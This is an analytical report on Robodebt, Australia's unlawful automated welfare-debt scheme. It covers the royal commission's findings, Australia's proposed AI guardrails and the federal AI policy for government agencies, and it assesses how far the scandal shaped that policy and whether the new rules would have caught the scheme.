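# Robodebt's influence on Australia's safe and responsible AI policy

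## What Robodebt was and what the royal commission recommended

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people. Many of the debts were based on income estimates that the law did not allow. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind it. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, investigated the scheme under Commissioner Catherine Holmes. It reported in July 2023, while the government was consulting on "safe and responsible AI". The software was only part of what went wrong, which affects how much AI policymakers could learn from Robodebt.

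### How the scheme produced a debt

Employers tell the Australian Taxation Office what they paid each worker over a financial year. People on benefits tell the welfare agency what they earned each fortnight, because the Social Security Act ties each fortnight's payment to that fortnight's income. Human Services had compared the two records for years before Robodebt. Holmes describes the older practice in the overview of the royal commission's report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. When the records didn't match, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if doubt remained, asked the employer for exact payment details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment.

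Robodebt replaced most of that work with a sequence that started from 866,857 old mismatches:

1. A computer compared the employer's annual figure with the income the person had declared.
2. Where the two differed, Human Services wrote to the person, asking for an explanation online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap or simply confirmed the annual figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. This step is income averaging.
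4. Where the averaged income was higher than the benefit rules allowed for a fortnight, the system treated the person as overpaid. Human Services issued a debt notice, commonly with a 10 per cent penalty on top.
5. The department then collected, through deductions from current benefits, repayment plans, debt collectors or the person's tax refund.

A simplified example, in Australian dollars, shows the error. Someone earns $26,000 over 13 fortnights of work, then spends 13 fortnights on a benefit with no earnings, and reports all of this correctly. Averaging assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $150, the system calculates an overpayment of $425 (half of $850) in each benefit fortnight, for a false debt of $425 × 13 = $5,525. A 10 per cent penalty would add $552.50. Averaging also understates what the person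 earned while working, but this does not reduce the false debt because the person received no benefit during that time. The calculation is accurate only for someone whose pay was the same every fortnight, which is seldom true of people who move on and off benefits.

People could avoid the debt by proving the estimate wrong, but that meant finding payslips up to five years old. The department's website had advised keeping them for six months, and some employers had closed. Some letters went to old addresses. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of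 those in the scheme's first online version. Human Services was by then sending 20,000 notices a week, the same as the number of reviews it had once done in a year.

### The numbers, the court cases and the compensation

Justice Beach (2026) gave the most recent official totals in the Federal Court case *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, and recovered about $751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

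Other published counts measure different things. The royal commission reported $746 million in refunds and $1.751 billion in cancelled debts. These figures differ slightly from the court's, probably because the amount refunded by a given date differs from the amount originally taken. The Prime Minister of Australia's media statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at "more than 500,000". That total probably includes people who received a letter but had no debt based on averaging. The reviews counted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) total about 1.15 million across the three online versions of the scheme, but one person could face more than one review.

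Two legal challenges in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, brought by a recipient named Masterton, government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove a debt. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) recounts that the second applicant, Deanna Amato, learned of a $2,754 debt only after the government had taken her tax refund, because the letters had gone to an old address. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave the same advice as the earlier lawyers. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone. Eight days later, the court made orders in the Amato case with the government's consent. The government conceded the point before any judge had ruled on averaging after a contested trial.

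A class action began on the day of the minister's announcement. In 2020 the government promised refunds, and in 2021 the court approved a further settlement of about $112 million. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two class members sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. After mediation in July 2025, the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more: $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million to administer it and $13.5 million in legal costs. Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026,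 schedules fixed payments by March 2027 and individually assessed payments from mid-2028.

The government had budgeted for Robodebt to save $4.772 billion, but the scheme lost money. The commission estimated that it saved $406 million and cost $971 million, a net loss of about $565 million, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

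### Failures of officials and failures of automation

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers inside Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A brief to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need a change in the law. Within weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging and said the department would not change how it assessed income. The commission concluded that one senior manager set out to mislead Cabinet, and that the head of Human Services knew the document was misleading and stayed silent. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, had read the February brief. In the commission's view, he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared.

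The departments also missed later chances to stop the scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the commission found that both departments deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then explained it away with a false account of changes to the scheme. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases without appealing, but continued the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave draft advice that the practice was not permissible, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. The commission also found that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, abused public power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

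These are an inquiry's findings. No court has tried the allegations of knowing illegality, because the 2025 agreement settled that claim too. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) separately investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, but looked only at particular events.

The software also had faults, many of which better engineering could have fixed. According to the overview in barnoldlaw, it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. Nobody had tested the screens with users before the launch. A computer generated the vast majority of the orders to seize tax refunds and bank balances, according to extracts from the report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

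People chose Robodebt's unlawful rule, income averaging, and staff could apply it as wrongly as a computer. In 2015, before the online system, Human Services ran a manual version in which staff used the same tax data to raise debts against people who did not respond, and its use of averaging rose sharply. The department's own analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount an officer worked out by hand. Automation made it practical to apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the conversation in which an officer might have noticed the mistake.

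Robodebt had a human in the loop for much of its life, although IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun as saying the report's key message was basically that there should have been "a human in the loop". In early 2017 Tudge had the department add a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. Most of the scheme's reviews took place after that change, and averaging still featured in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debts over the next three financial years. A whistle-blower had complained that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence already on file, and a human check does little when the person doing it has to apply the same rule and may not look at anything that would contradict it.

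### Automated decision-making and AI

Sun also observed that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system", which is correct under the government's definitions. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) describes automated decision-making (ADM) as using technology to automate a decision-making process. The computer may make the whole decision or only part of it, such as finding facts or recommending an outcome to an official. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

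Automated decision-making (ADM) is defined by the job a system does, and AI by the method it uses. A program that calculates a pension from a formula in an Act is ADM without AI, and most federal ADM is similarly simple and rules-based. A tool that drafts an official's emails may use AI without making decisions about anyone. The two overlap where, for example, machine learning compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph as part of an official decision. Like the pension program, Robodebt was ADM without AI, because people wrote its rules in advance and the system inferred none of them. A law covering only AI systems would therefore not apply to a scheme like Robodebt, however much harm it did, but a law on ADM would.

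### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The commission gave automation a chapter, the seventeenth, and attached two recommendations to it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) framed both as things the Commonwealth "should consider". Recommendation 17.1 is for legislative reform to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Wherever ADM is in use, it adds three requirements:

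- people affected by a decision should have a clear path to seek review;
- departmental websites should tell the public that ADM is in use and explain in plain language how it works;
- departments should make business rules and algorithms available, so that independent experts can examine them.

In Recommendation 17.2, the commission proposed a new body, or a larger role for an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making (ADM). The body would audit the technical side of ADM systems and their effects on fairness, bias and ease of use. The recommendation does not list lawfulness, the point on which Robodebt failed. The commission dealt with lawfulness mainly in other recommendations, such as requiring budget proposals to disclose any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and giving officials a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman. Most of the report's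 remedies concern lawyers, budgets, oversight bodies and the treatment of people on benefits.

Sources differ on whether the royal commission made 56 or 57 recommendations. The commission's page gives the total as 57 but numbers only 56. The extra item is an unnumbered closing observation that Parliament should repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which keeps Cabinet documents confidential. The government counted it separately and rejected it.

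In November 2023 the government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 of the commission's recommendations. On automation, the response from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet contains a weaker promise and a stronger one. The government would "consider opportunities to progress legislative reforms", and it had "committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework to support automated decision-making", in line with the commission's principles. It set no date for either. A year later the Attorney-General's Department restated the position in the weaker form, saying the government had committed to consider legislation and agreed to consider an audit body. Because the commission had only asked the government to consider these steps, the government could accept both recommendations in full without having to pass a law or create an audit body.

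### How far one case can reach

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. This unusually good evidence allowed it to trace a single legal error from an office memo to a debt collector's call. The case is strong proof that a simple automated rule can do harm on a national scale, and that tribunals, lawyers and an ombudsman can all fail to stop it.

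The Robodebt case does not show how often such failures happen, because Holmes was appointed to examine a scheme that had already failed, and systems that work properly do not get royal commissions. The Attorney-General's Department argues that well-designed ADM can apply complicated law more accurately and consistently than staff do, and Robodebt does not refute that. The case also could not reveal much about faults peculiar to machine learning, such as bias picked up from training data, because the scheme did not use AI. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes a passage from Chapter 17 on the need for AI and ADM systems to be "robust, secure and safe". That is sensible advice, but Robodebt is not evidence for the part about AI.

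The remedies are less certain than the diagnosis, because no inquiry can test whether an auditor would have changed what happened. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a former tribunal member and an early critic of averaging, argues that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of harm. The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry is a reason to take this concern seriously, because the office did examine Robodebt's business rules, with considerable input from Human Services staff, and concluded that they accurately captured the requirements of the law.

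## What the AI consultation and guardrails papers took from Robodebt

Between June 2023 and September 2024 the Australian government published three papers on "safe and responsible AI": a discussion paper, an interim response to the comments on that paper, and a proposals paper with ten draft duties for high-risk AI. The interim response and the proposals paper each mention Robodebt once, only to refer to reforms under way elsewhere in government. Several of the proposed duties correspond to failures in Robodebt, but the department that drafted them based them mainly on European and Canadian models.

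### A consultation that overlapped with the royal commission

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened its consultation on 1 June 2023, five weeks before the royal commission reported. The discussion paper therefore could not address the commission's findings, although Robodebt had been public knowledge for years. The Australian Government wanted advice on gaps in its existing rules for AI and how to fill them. The consultation excluded several subjects, including jobs, national security and purely military uses.

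The discussion paper's scope included schemes like Robodebt. The law firm Cornwalls explained in *Mind the Gap* that the paper covered automated decision-making (ADM) even where it might not use AI. But the paper's examples of high risk were surgical robots and self-driving cars, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), which said the paper tied high risk to impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual".

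Submissions were originally due on 26 July, 19 days after the commission's report. The consultation eventually ran until 4 August, which gave anyone who wanted to use the findings four weeks at most. The Australian Government received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls, and more than 200 attended roundtables.

Robodebt did not use AI, but some commentators treated it as a lesson about AI. Conventus Law, a legal news site, overstated the connection by calling the commission's report a stark reminder of AI's risks and describing the inquiry as specifically concerned with the government's use of AI and automated decision-making.

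### What the submissions asked for

Several submissions to the AI consultation proposed remedies that would suit a scheme like Robodebt. The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, in its *Safe Responsible AI Submission* (2023), asked for exemplary damages for people harmed by government systems. These damages punish the wrongdoer as well as compensating the victim, and the group hoped the cost would push the government to meet its obligations. It also wanted to ban uses with unacceptable risk and replace voluntary principles with binding regulation.

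Academics put more weight on courts and prevention. In *Responsible AI Submission*, Simcock and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology called for legal protection of judicial review of automated decisions and a statutory requirement for human oversight. Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues (2023) wrote *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). They asked for more ways to enforce the law and for steps to reduce risk before a system is used.

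Prevention is the best remedy for what happened in Robodebt. Damages arrive years late, as they did in the Robodebt class action. Judicial review was available throughout the scheme, but it works only if someone brings a case and the government does not concede before a judge can rule. Measures taken before launch could in principle prevent the debts, provided that whoever checks the system also checks whether its rules are lawful.

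Public bodies also took part. The Australian Human Rights Commission discussed government and private-company ADM separately, and covered human rights impact assessments in another section. The NSW Ombudsman (2023), who handles complaints about agencies in New South Wales, referred the department to a special report already before the state parliament.

A remedy that fits Robodebt may not have come from it, because some groups were asking for rules on automated decisions before Commissioner Holmes made any findings. The Queensland academics drew on work that began in 2018, Electronic Frontiers Australia referred to its own 2019 submission on AI ethics, and the NSW Ombudsman relied on an existing report.

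Two submissions from January 2025 cite Robodebt by name to argue for reform, but both answered the Attorney-General's Department's separate consultation on government use of automated decision-making (ADM). In *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025), the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney called the scheme "the impetus for this consultation". It stressed protection from harm and wanted law and policy to make ADM lawful, effective and accountable. In its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025), the Australian Information Industry Association used Robodebt to argue that poorly managed ADM can damage public trust, and urged the government to address Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. Because both submissions answered a paper that the royal commission had prompted, their references to Robodebt are little evidence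 of its weight in the AI consultation.

### One mention in the interim response

In January 2024 the government reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. Industry groups mostly wanted to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. The government promised to consider mandatory guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability in high-risk settings.

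The interim response names Robodebt once in its main text, in a list of related initiatives. Under privacy reform, the Australian Government noted that proposals following the royal commission would increase the "transparency and integrity" of automated decision-making that uses personal information. The interim response does not give Robodebt as a reason for the guardrails. The privacy heading also covers only part of the scandal, because the central fault was a debt calculation that the law did not allow.

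### One mention in the proposals paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, in September 2024. The paper mentions Robodebt only once, on page 56 of 67, in an attachment on related government work. The department explained there that the Attorney-General's Department was developing a legal framework for automated decision-making in government services, in response to Recommendation 17.1, and that the framework might cover systems run by AI.

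The paper's long account of harms that AI has already caused leaves out Robodebt, an obvious candidate as Australia's best-documented failure of government automation. The department described recruitment software that discriminated against women, a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match, and moderation tools that suppressed legitimate images of women's bodies. It also covered the use of First Nations art without permission, deepfake pornography, and the death of a Belgian man whom a chatbot had reportedly encouraged to kill himself. Most of the named cases happened overseas.

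The most likely reason the list omits Robodebt is that the paper was about AI, which the department distinguished from simpler software that follows prewritten rules. This cannot fully explain the omission, because the list includes Britain's abandoned 2020 exam grades, which came from a statistical formula hardly closer to modern AI than Robodebt was. The division of work between departments may also have mattered. The Attorney-General's Department was already responsible for government automated decision-making, so the industry department could leave Robodebt to it.

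### Principles for deciding what is high-risk

The ten guardrails would apply to developers, who build AI, and to deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. A government agency could be either. For AI with a known or foreseeable use, an organisation would decide whether the use was high-risk by considering six principles together:

- harm to a person's human rights;
- harm to physical or mental health or safety;
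- adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person;
- harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law;
- the severity and extent of all these harms, including how many people they affect and how likely they are.

The principle on legal effects comes closest to Robodebt. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources considered it especially relevant where people cannot opt out of a system or where the system affects their access to essential services. The department expected the principle to "capture use of AI by government service providers" that could harm people. It would almost certainly cover an AI system that raised welfare debts, since a debt changes a person's legal position and nobody on a benefit can opt out of the agency that pays it. Several of the other principles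 would also apply, because Robodebt harmed mental health and affected hundreds of thousands of people.

The department proposed a different test for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It wanted the guardrails to cover all of these models because nobody can foresee every use of them.

### The ten guardrails and the royal commission's findings

In shortened form, the guardrails would require an organisation to:

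1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with regulation;
2. run a risk management process;
3. protect its systems and manage the quality and origin of data;
4. test systems before use and monitor them afterwards;
5. make meaningful human oversight possible;
6. tell people when AI makes or informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has generated content;
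7. give affected people a way to challenge the use of AI or its outcomes;
8. share information with other organisations in the AI supply chain;
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance;
10. complete a conformity assessment, which certifies compliance, before deployment and periodically afterwards.

The guardrails on human oversight, contestability and record-keeping correspond most directly to the royal commission's findings. For oversight, the department wanted a qualified person who could interpret the system's output, understand its limits and intervene. Where real-time supervision was impractical, a person should at least be able to review and reverse decisions later. This is a higher standard than Robodebt's 2017 manual step, in which staff could not check results against evidence already on file. But the guardrail's description focuses on judging whether a system's output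 is accurate, and Robodebt's staff also needed the authority to question the legal rule that produced the output.

The contestability guardrail is a closer match. Organisations would need an internal complaints process, a person responsible for intervening when someone complains, and enough information for the complaint to be meaningful. Robodebt's unexplained debt notices would not have met these requirements, and Recommendation 17.1 contains much the same measures. However, the department gave different reasons for the guardrail, citing public trust and the danger that AI could amplify bias based on race or gender.

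The record-keeping guardrail would require organisations to keep design specifications, test results, data descriptions, and assessments of risk and human oversight, and to give them to authorities on request. This partly meets the commission's call for departments to open business rules and algorithms to independent experts, but it guarantees access only to authorities and assessors. It does less to address the way officials hid Robodebt's problems, because the document that Social Services withheld from the Ombudsman in 2017 was legal advice, which is not on the guardrail's list of records.

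### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department asked for views on three ways to make the guardrails binding.

| Option | How the guardrails would take effect | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific approach | Departments add them to existing laws, one field at a time | Existing regulators, using their existing powers |
| Framework law | One Act defines high risk and the guardrails, which bind only where other laws adopt them | Existing regulators, using existing penalties |
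| AI Act | One Act imposes them directly, with exceptions where other laws already give similar protection | A new AI regulator, or an existing one with a larger role |

The department judged that changing existing laws would be familiar to businesses and avoid duplicate rules, but could be slow and would probably worsen gaps between sectors. A framework law would make definitions consistent but would still depend on how far existing laws reached. Only an AI Act would also make enforcement consistent and reliably place duties on developers before their products were used. Its main disadvantages were that it might overlap with existing laws and that setting up a regulator would take time and money.

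### European and Canadian models

Foreign law explains the guardrails better than Robodebt does. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said it had based them partly on the EU's AI Act and on a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. It described the principles for high-risk use as similar to those of the EU and Canada. It also argued that rules that work alongside those of other countries would make compliance cheaper for Australian exporters and attract foreign investment.

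The dates support this account. The European Commission proposed its law in 2021 and Canada's government introduced its bill in 2022, both before Holmes reported. The passage in the proposals paper that most resembles Robodebt also comes from the EU. In a table of high-risk uses abroad, the department reproduced the EU's entry for AI that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" public benefits. Robodebt reclaimed benefits, but the paper does not connect the entry to the scheme.

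The department cites particular EU or Canadian provisions when describing seven of the guardrails, but not when describing those for risk management, human oversight and contestability. Human oversight and contestability are among the guardrails that best fit Robodebt, so some domestic influence remains possible.

Other sources are more likely, however. Elsewhere in the paper, the department listed human oversight among Canada's planned requirements for general-purpose models, and submissions to the 2023 consultation had asked for a "human-in-the-loop". Contestability was already one of Australia's AI Ethics Principles, a voluntary code from 2019 that the department said it was putting into practice across its AI policy. That principle calls for a timely process for people to challenge an AI system's use or outcomes, and the guardrail uses almost the same wording.

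Citations are limited evidence for or against influence. *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024) reported that the government had cited the research centre's submission. The interim response cites the submission as the source of a diagram of the harms that can arise at each stage of an AI system's life, but this does not show that the government adopted the centre's ideas on enforcement. The proposals paper cites *Response to ‘Safe and responsible AI in Australia’ Discussion Paper* (Cusworth, 2023), written for Women With Disabilities Australia, as a source on discriminatory predictions of criminal behaviour. Such a citation shows where a point came from, but the policy might have been the same without it.

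A paper's failure to mention Robodebt doesn't settle whether the scandal influenced it, either. Officials may leave out an influence because every reader knows about it, or because the subject embarrasses their colleagues. They may cite foreign laws partly to reassure business. Robodebt could have made ministers more willing to regulate without appearing in their published reasons. Showing this would take drafts, advice to ministers or interviews indicating that someone changed a decision because of the scandal. The public papers contain no such evidence, and the guardrails would probably have looked much the same if Robodebt had never happened.

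### What became of the guardrails

The government did not adopt the ten mandatory guardrails. Its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relied on existing laws instead. The government repeated this position in April 2026 in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). To deal with AI's risks, it would "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks". It would also promote responsible practices and work with other countries on common standards.

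This is a marked change from September 2024, when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that consultations had shown the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The new position is closest to the domain-specific option, but without a commitment to add the guardrails to each law. The department's earlier arguments for and against that option still apply. Businesses and regulators know the existing laws, and the government can learn as it goes. But existing laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened, many do not cover developers, and regulators short of money or expertise may give AI a low priority.

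The government's promise on Recommendation 17.1 still stood after the guardrails were dropped, because the Attorney-General's Department was handling automated decision-making separately. But dropping the guardrails removed the proposed duties that would have applied to both public agencies and private companies, including the duty to give people a way to challenge an AI system's decisions.

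## Whether the new AI rules would have caught Robodebt

Most federal agencies in Australia have had to follow a policy on their own use of AI since September 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on digital projects, wrote the policy and kept it after the government dropped the proposed guardrails. The policy would not have applied to Robodebt, which did not use AI. If it had, several of its questions would have exposed the scheme's faults, but the departments running the scheme would have been the ones answering them.

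### What the DTA policy requires

The policy binds departments and other agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025). The DTA only encourages government bodies with a separate legal identity to follow it. The policy excludes the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, which includes the intelligence work of the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs. Neither exclusion would cover the departments behind Robodebt.

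*AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) identifies two mandatory requirements in the first version of the policy: each agency had to appoint an accountable official and publish a transparency statement, a public account of how it uses and governs AI. The official also had to tell the DTA about new high-risk uses. However, under the DTA's *Standard for accountable officials*, the official was responsible for carrying out the policy, not for the agency's AI systems.

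Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025 and added duties for individual uses of AI. The DTA's *Strategy and oversight* and *AI use case impact assessment* pages set out the main changes.

| Duty | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable official | Required | Required |
| Transparency statement | Required | Required |
| Named owner for each in-scope use | Not required | Required by 15 December 2026 |
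| Internal register of in-scope uses | Not required | Required by 15 December 2026; agencies share it with the DTA every six months |
| Impact assessment | Not required | Required for new in-scope uses by 15 December 2026 and existing ones by 30 April 2027 |
| High-risk uses | Agency notifies the DTA | Agency also puts a board or senior executive in charge and reviews the use every year |

The DTA's *Appendix A* and the appendices that follow it give the test for scope. A use of AI is in scope if it meets any of five criteria:

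- its failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm;
- it will materially influence administrative decisions that affect people;
- the public may deal with it directly, or feel a significant effect from it, without human review;
- it uses personal, sensitive or security-classified data;
- the DTA has declared it an elevated risk.

Officials assess an in-scope use with either the impact assessment tool, which is a 12-section questionnaire, or their own equivalent process. The tool's first four sections include ratings for eight kinds of risk. If every rating is low, the assessment can stop there; otherwise officials complete the rest. A high rating does not block a system. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Standard for accountability* says that notifying the DTA is "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case". In December 2025 the DTA was also planning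 a committee to advise on high-risk uses (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

The DTA released a separate AI technical standard in mid-2025 to help agencies build transparency, accountability and safety into their systems, according to GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* (2025). It gives guidance for each stage of a system's life, from design onwards. Agencies do not have to follow it, but accountable officials should "strongly" encourage its use, and the internal registers record whether a project has applied it fully, partly or not at all.

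### Robodebt under the definition of AI

The policy covers only AI, and its definition depends on whether a system infers how to generate its outputs. On the natural reading, Robodebt falls outside that definition because it did not work out its own method, although it did infer in the everyday sense when it guessed a person's fortnightly income from an annual total. Carney considers it "a stretch" to call Robodebt even automated decision-making (ADM), since it mostly removed human investigation from an existing data-matching process.

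The policy does not cover automated decision-making (ADM) without AI. Its appendices list automated "discretionary decisions" as an area that needs care, but only where an agency uses AI to make them. They also list a guide to ADM among related frameworks. The department running Robodebt would therefore have had no duty under the policy to assess the scheme, register it or include it in a transparency statement.

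The policy's rules on scope, oversight and assessment do not mention Robodebt. The DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) mentions it once, in a note that the Attorney-General's Department is developing a law on automated decision-making in response to Recommendation 17.1. The 2024 proposals paper also mentions Robodebt only as the reason for another department's work.

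Under the policy, an agency that used machine learning to choose which welfare records to check would have to assess that tool. It would not have to assess a fixed formula that then calculated the debts, even if the formula did most of the harm.

### If the policy had covered Robodebt

If the DTA had written its policy before 2015 and applied it to all automated decisions, Robodebt would have met several of the criteria for being in scope, because it used personal data and determined whether people owed money. An honest official could hardly have rated the risk of harm as low. However, none of the tool's eight risk categories is about unlawfulness. They cover access to services, discrimination, stereotyping, harm, privacy, two kinds of security risk and public confidence.

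The tool deals with the law in other sections. The DTA advises agencies to get legal advice, and says they generally need express authority in an Act to automate a decision under it. This would not necessarily have exposed Robodebt's central fault, because a law can allow a computer to make a decision without allowing anyone to prove a debt by averaging income. A later question is more likely to have done so, because it requires officials to identify legislation that restricts a system's design or outputs. An obvious answer was the Social Security Act, which had a fortnightly income test.

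Officials must also record whether they have sought legal advice. To keep the advice confidential, the DTA tells them to summarise its subject and leave out its content. With the 2014 advice on file, an official at Social Services could truthfully have answered "yes" and written "lawfulness of debt calculation", without revealing that the lawyers had doubts. Even so, if the Ombudsman had seen the entry in 2017, the Ombudsman would have known that the advice existed and could have asked for it.

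The section on reliability would have exposed the false debts more directly, because it requires officials to explain why their data suit the purpose. An annual tax figure does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The DTA also suggests comparing a system's results with those of staff. Human Services did this in 2014 and found that the two rarely matched, so the system would have failed any sensible accuracy target.

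Testing could have revealed another warning sign. Averaging should have produced credits as well as debts, as The Conversation's *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land* explains. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights on a benefit, then nothing for 13 fortnights off it. Averaging assigns $500 to each fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150, the correct reduction is $425 a fortnight, but the averaged figure gives $175. The government would appear to have underpaid this person by $250 a fortnight, or $3,250 in total. A test on a broad sample of records, including those without a mismatch, would have found such cases.

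The DTA also asks what an agency learned from any pilot and how it changed its plans. An honest answer about the 2015 pilots would have disclosed that few people responded and that the scheme would therefore rely heavily on averaging.

Agencies should consider whether the human decision-maker can override the system and has enough information to oversee it. Robodebt's manual step would have failed both tests. The advice on notices also fits the scheme closely. Agencies should tell people when AI has materially influenced a decision with a legal or significant effect on them, and how to challenge it. They should also be able to explain the result, which Robodebt's debt notices did not do.

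The department could still have kept details of the scheme from the wider public. The DTA accepts that agencies may limit what they publish about a system if publication would significantly increase the risk of fraud or non-compliance. A department looking for overpayments could easily have argued that publication carried this risk.

All these answers assume that officials would have completed the tool honestly. Under Robodebt, they had adverse legal advice, staff complaints and figures showing errors, and they withheld or disregarded much of it. A named owner and a written record might have made someone more cautious, or the same people might have written reassuring answers and approved them. A hypothetical test can show that a rule requires officials to address the right question, but not how they would have answered it under pressure to deliver savings.

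The policy has few safeguards against dishonest or careless assessments. Agency staff approve their own assessments, and the DTA receives the registers but does not have to approve the systems in them. Weatherall and colleagues found that neither the policy nor its transparency standard sets consequences for a breach. They also doubt that a court would enforce either document, because Australian courts are reluctant to give a remedy for breach of a policy.

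The ten proposed guardrails would have been legally binding, but they too covered only AI, so they would not have applied to Robodebt. If they had applied, the duties on data and testing should have exposed the false debts, and the duty on human oversight the weak manual step. The department would also have needed a conformity assessment before launch. But none of the ten specifically required a check that the rule behind a decision was lawful, so Robodebt's lack of legal authority might still have gone unnoticed.

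### Whether Robodebt is a warning about AI

Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, thinks people have unfairly blamed AI for Robodebt. Bushell-Embling (2023), in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, quotes him as saying the scheme involved "no AI used at all", only human decisions applied at scale. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, took a similar view before the royal commission began, blaming a policy that used computers unlawfully. Carney cites a 2025 article in which Paul Henman argues that Robodebt was not a "techno-failure" and points to a public service too responsive to ministers. On this view, rules for AI do not address what went wrong, because better software would not have made officials obey the law.

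Van den Hengel is right about the technology, but he goes too far when he adds, "If AI had been involved we'd never have had Robodebt." He argues that AI has no ideology, but he also describes AI as programs that do what people ask, and ministers who wanted savings could have asked an AI system to find debts.

In *Robodebt*, the public policy scholar Don Moynihan calls such cases "canaries in the coalmine" for governments that hope to replace staff with AI or simpler algorithms. The failures he describes do not depend on the type of software. The department put the burden of proof on the public, treated silence as acceptance of the debt and dismissed warnings from its own staff. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2023) also drew lessons for AI from the royal commission, including that people should know when AI is making a decision that affects them.

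AI could make some of these failures harder to find. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that Robodebt's algorithm was simple enough for its harms to be entirely predictable, and that complexity can worsen problems with fairness and transparency. Lawyers could see from a short description of income averaging that it conflicted with the Act, but a machine-learning model would be harder for them to check because nobody writes out its rules in advance.

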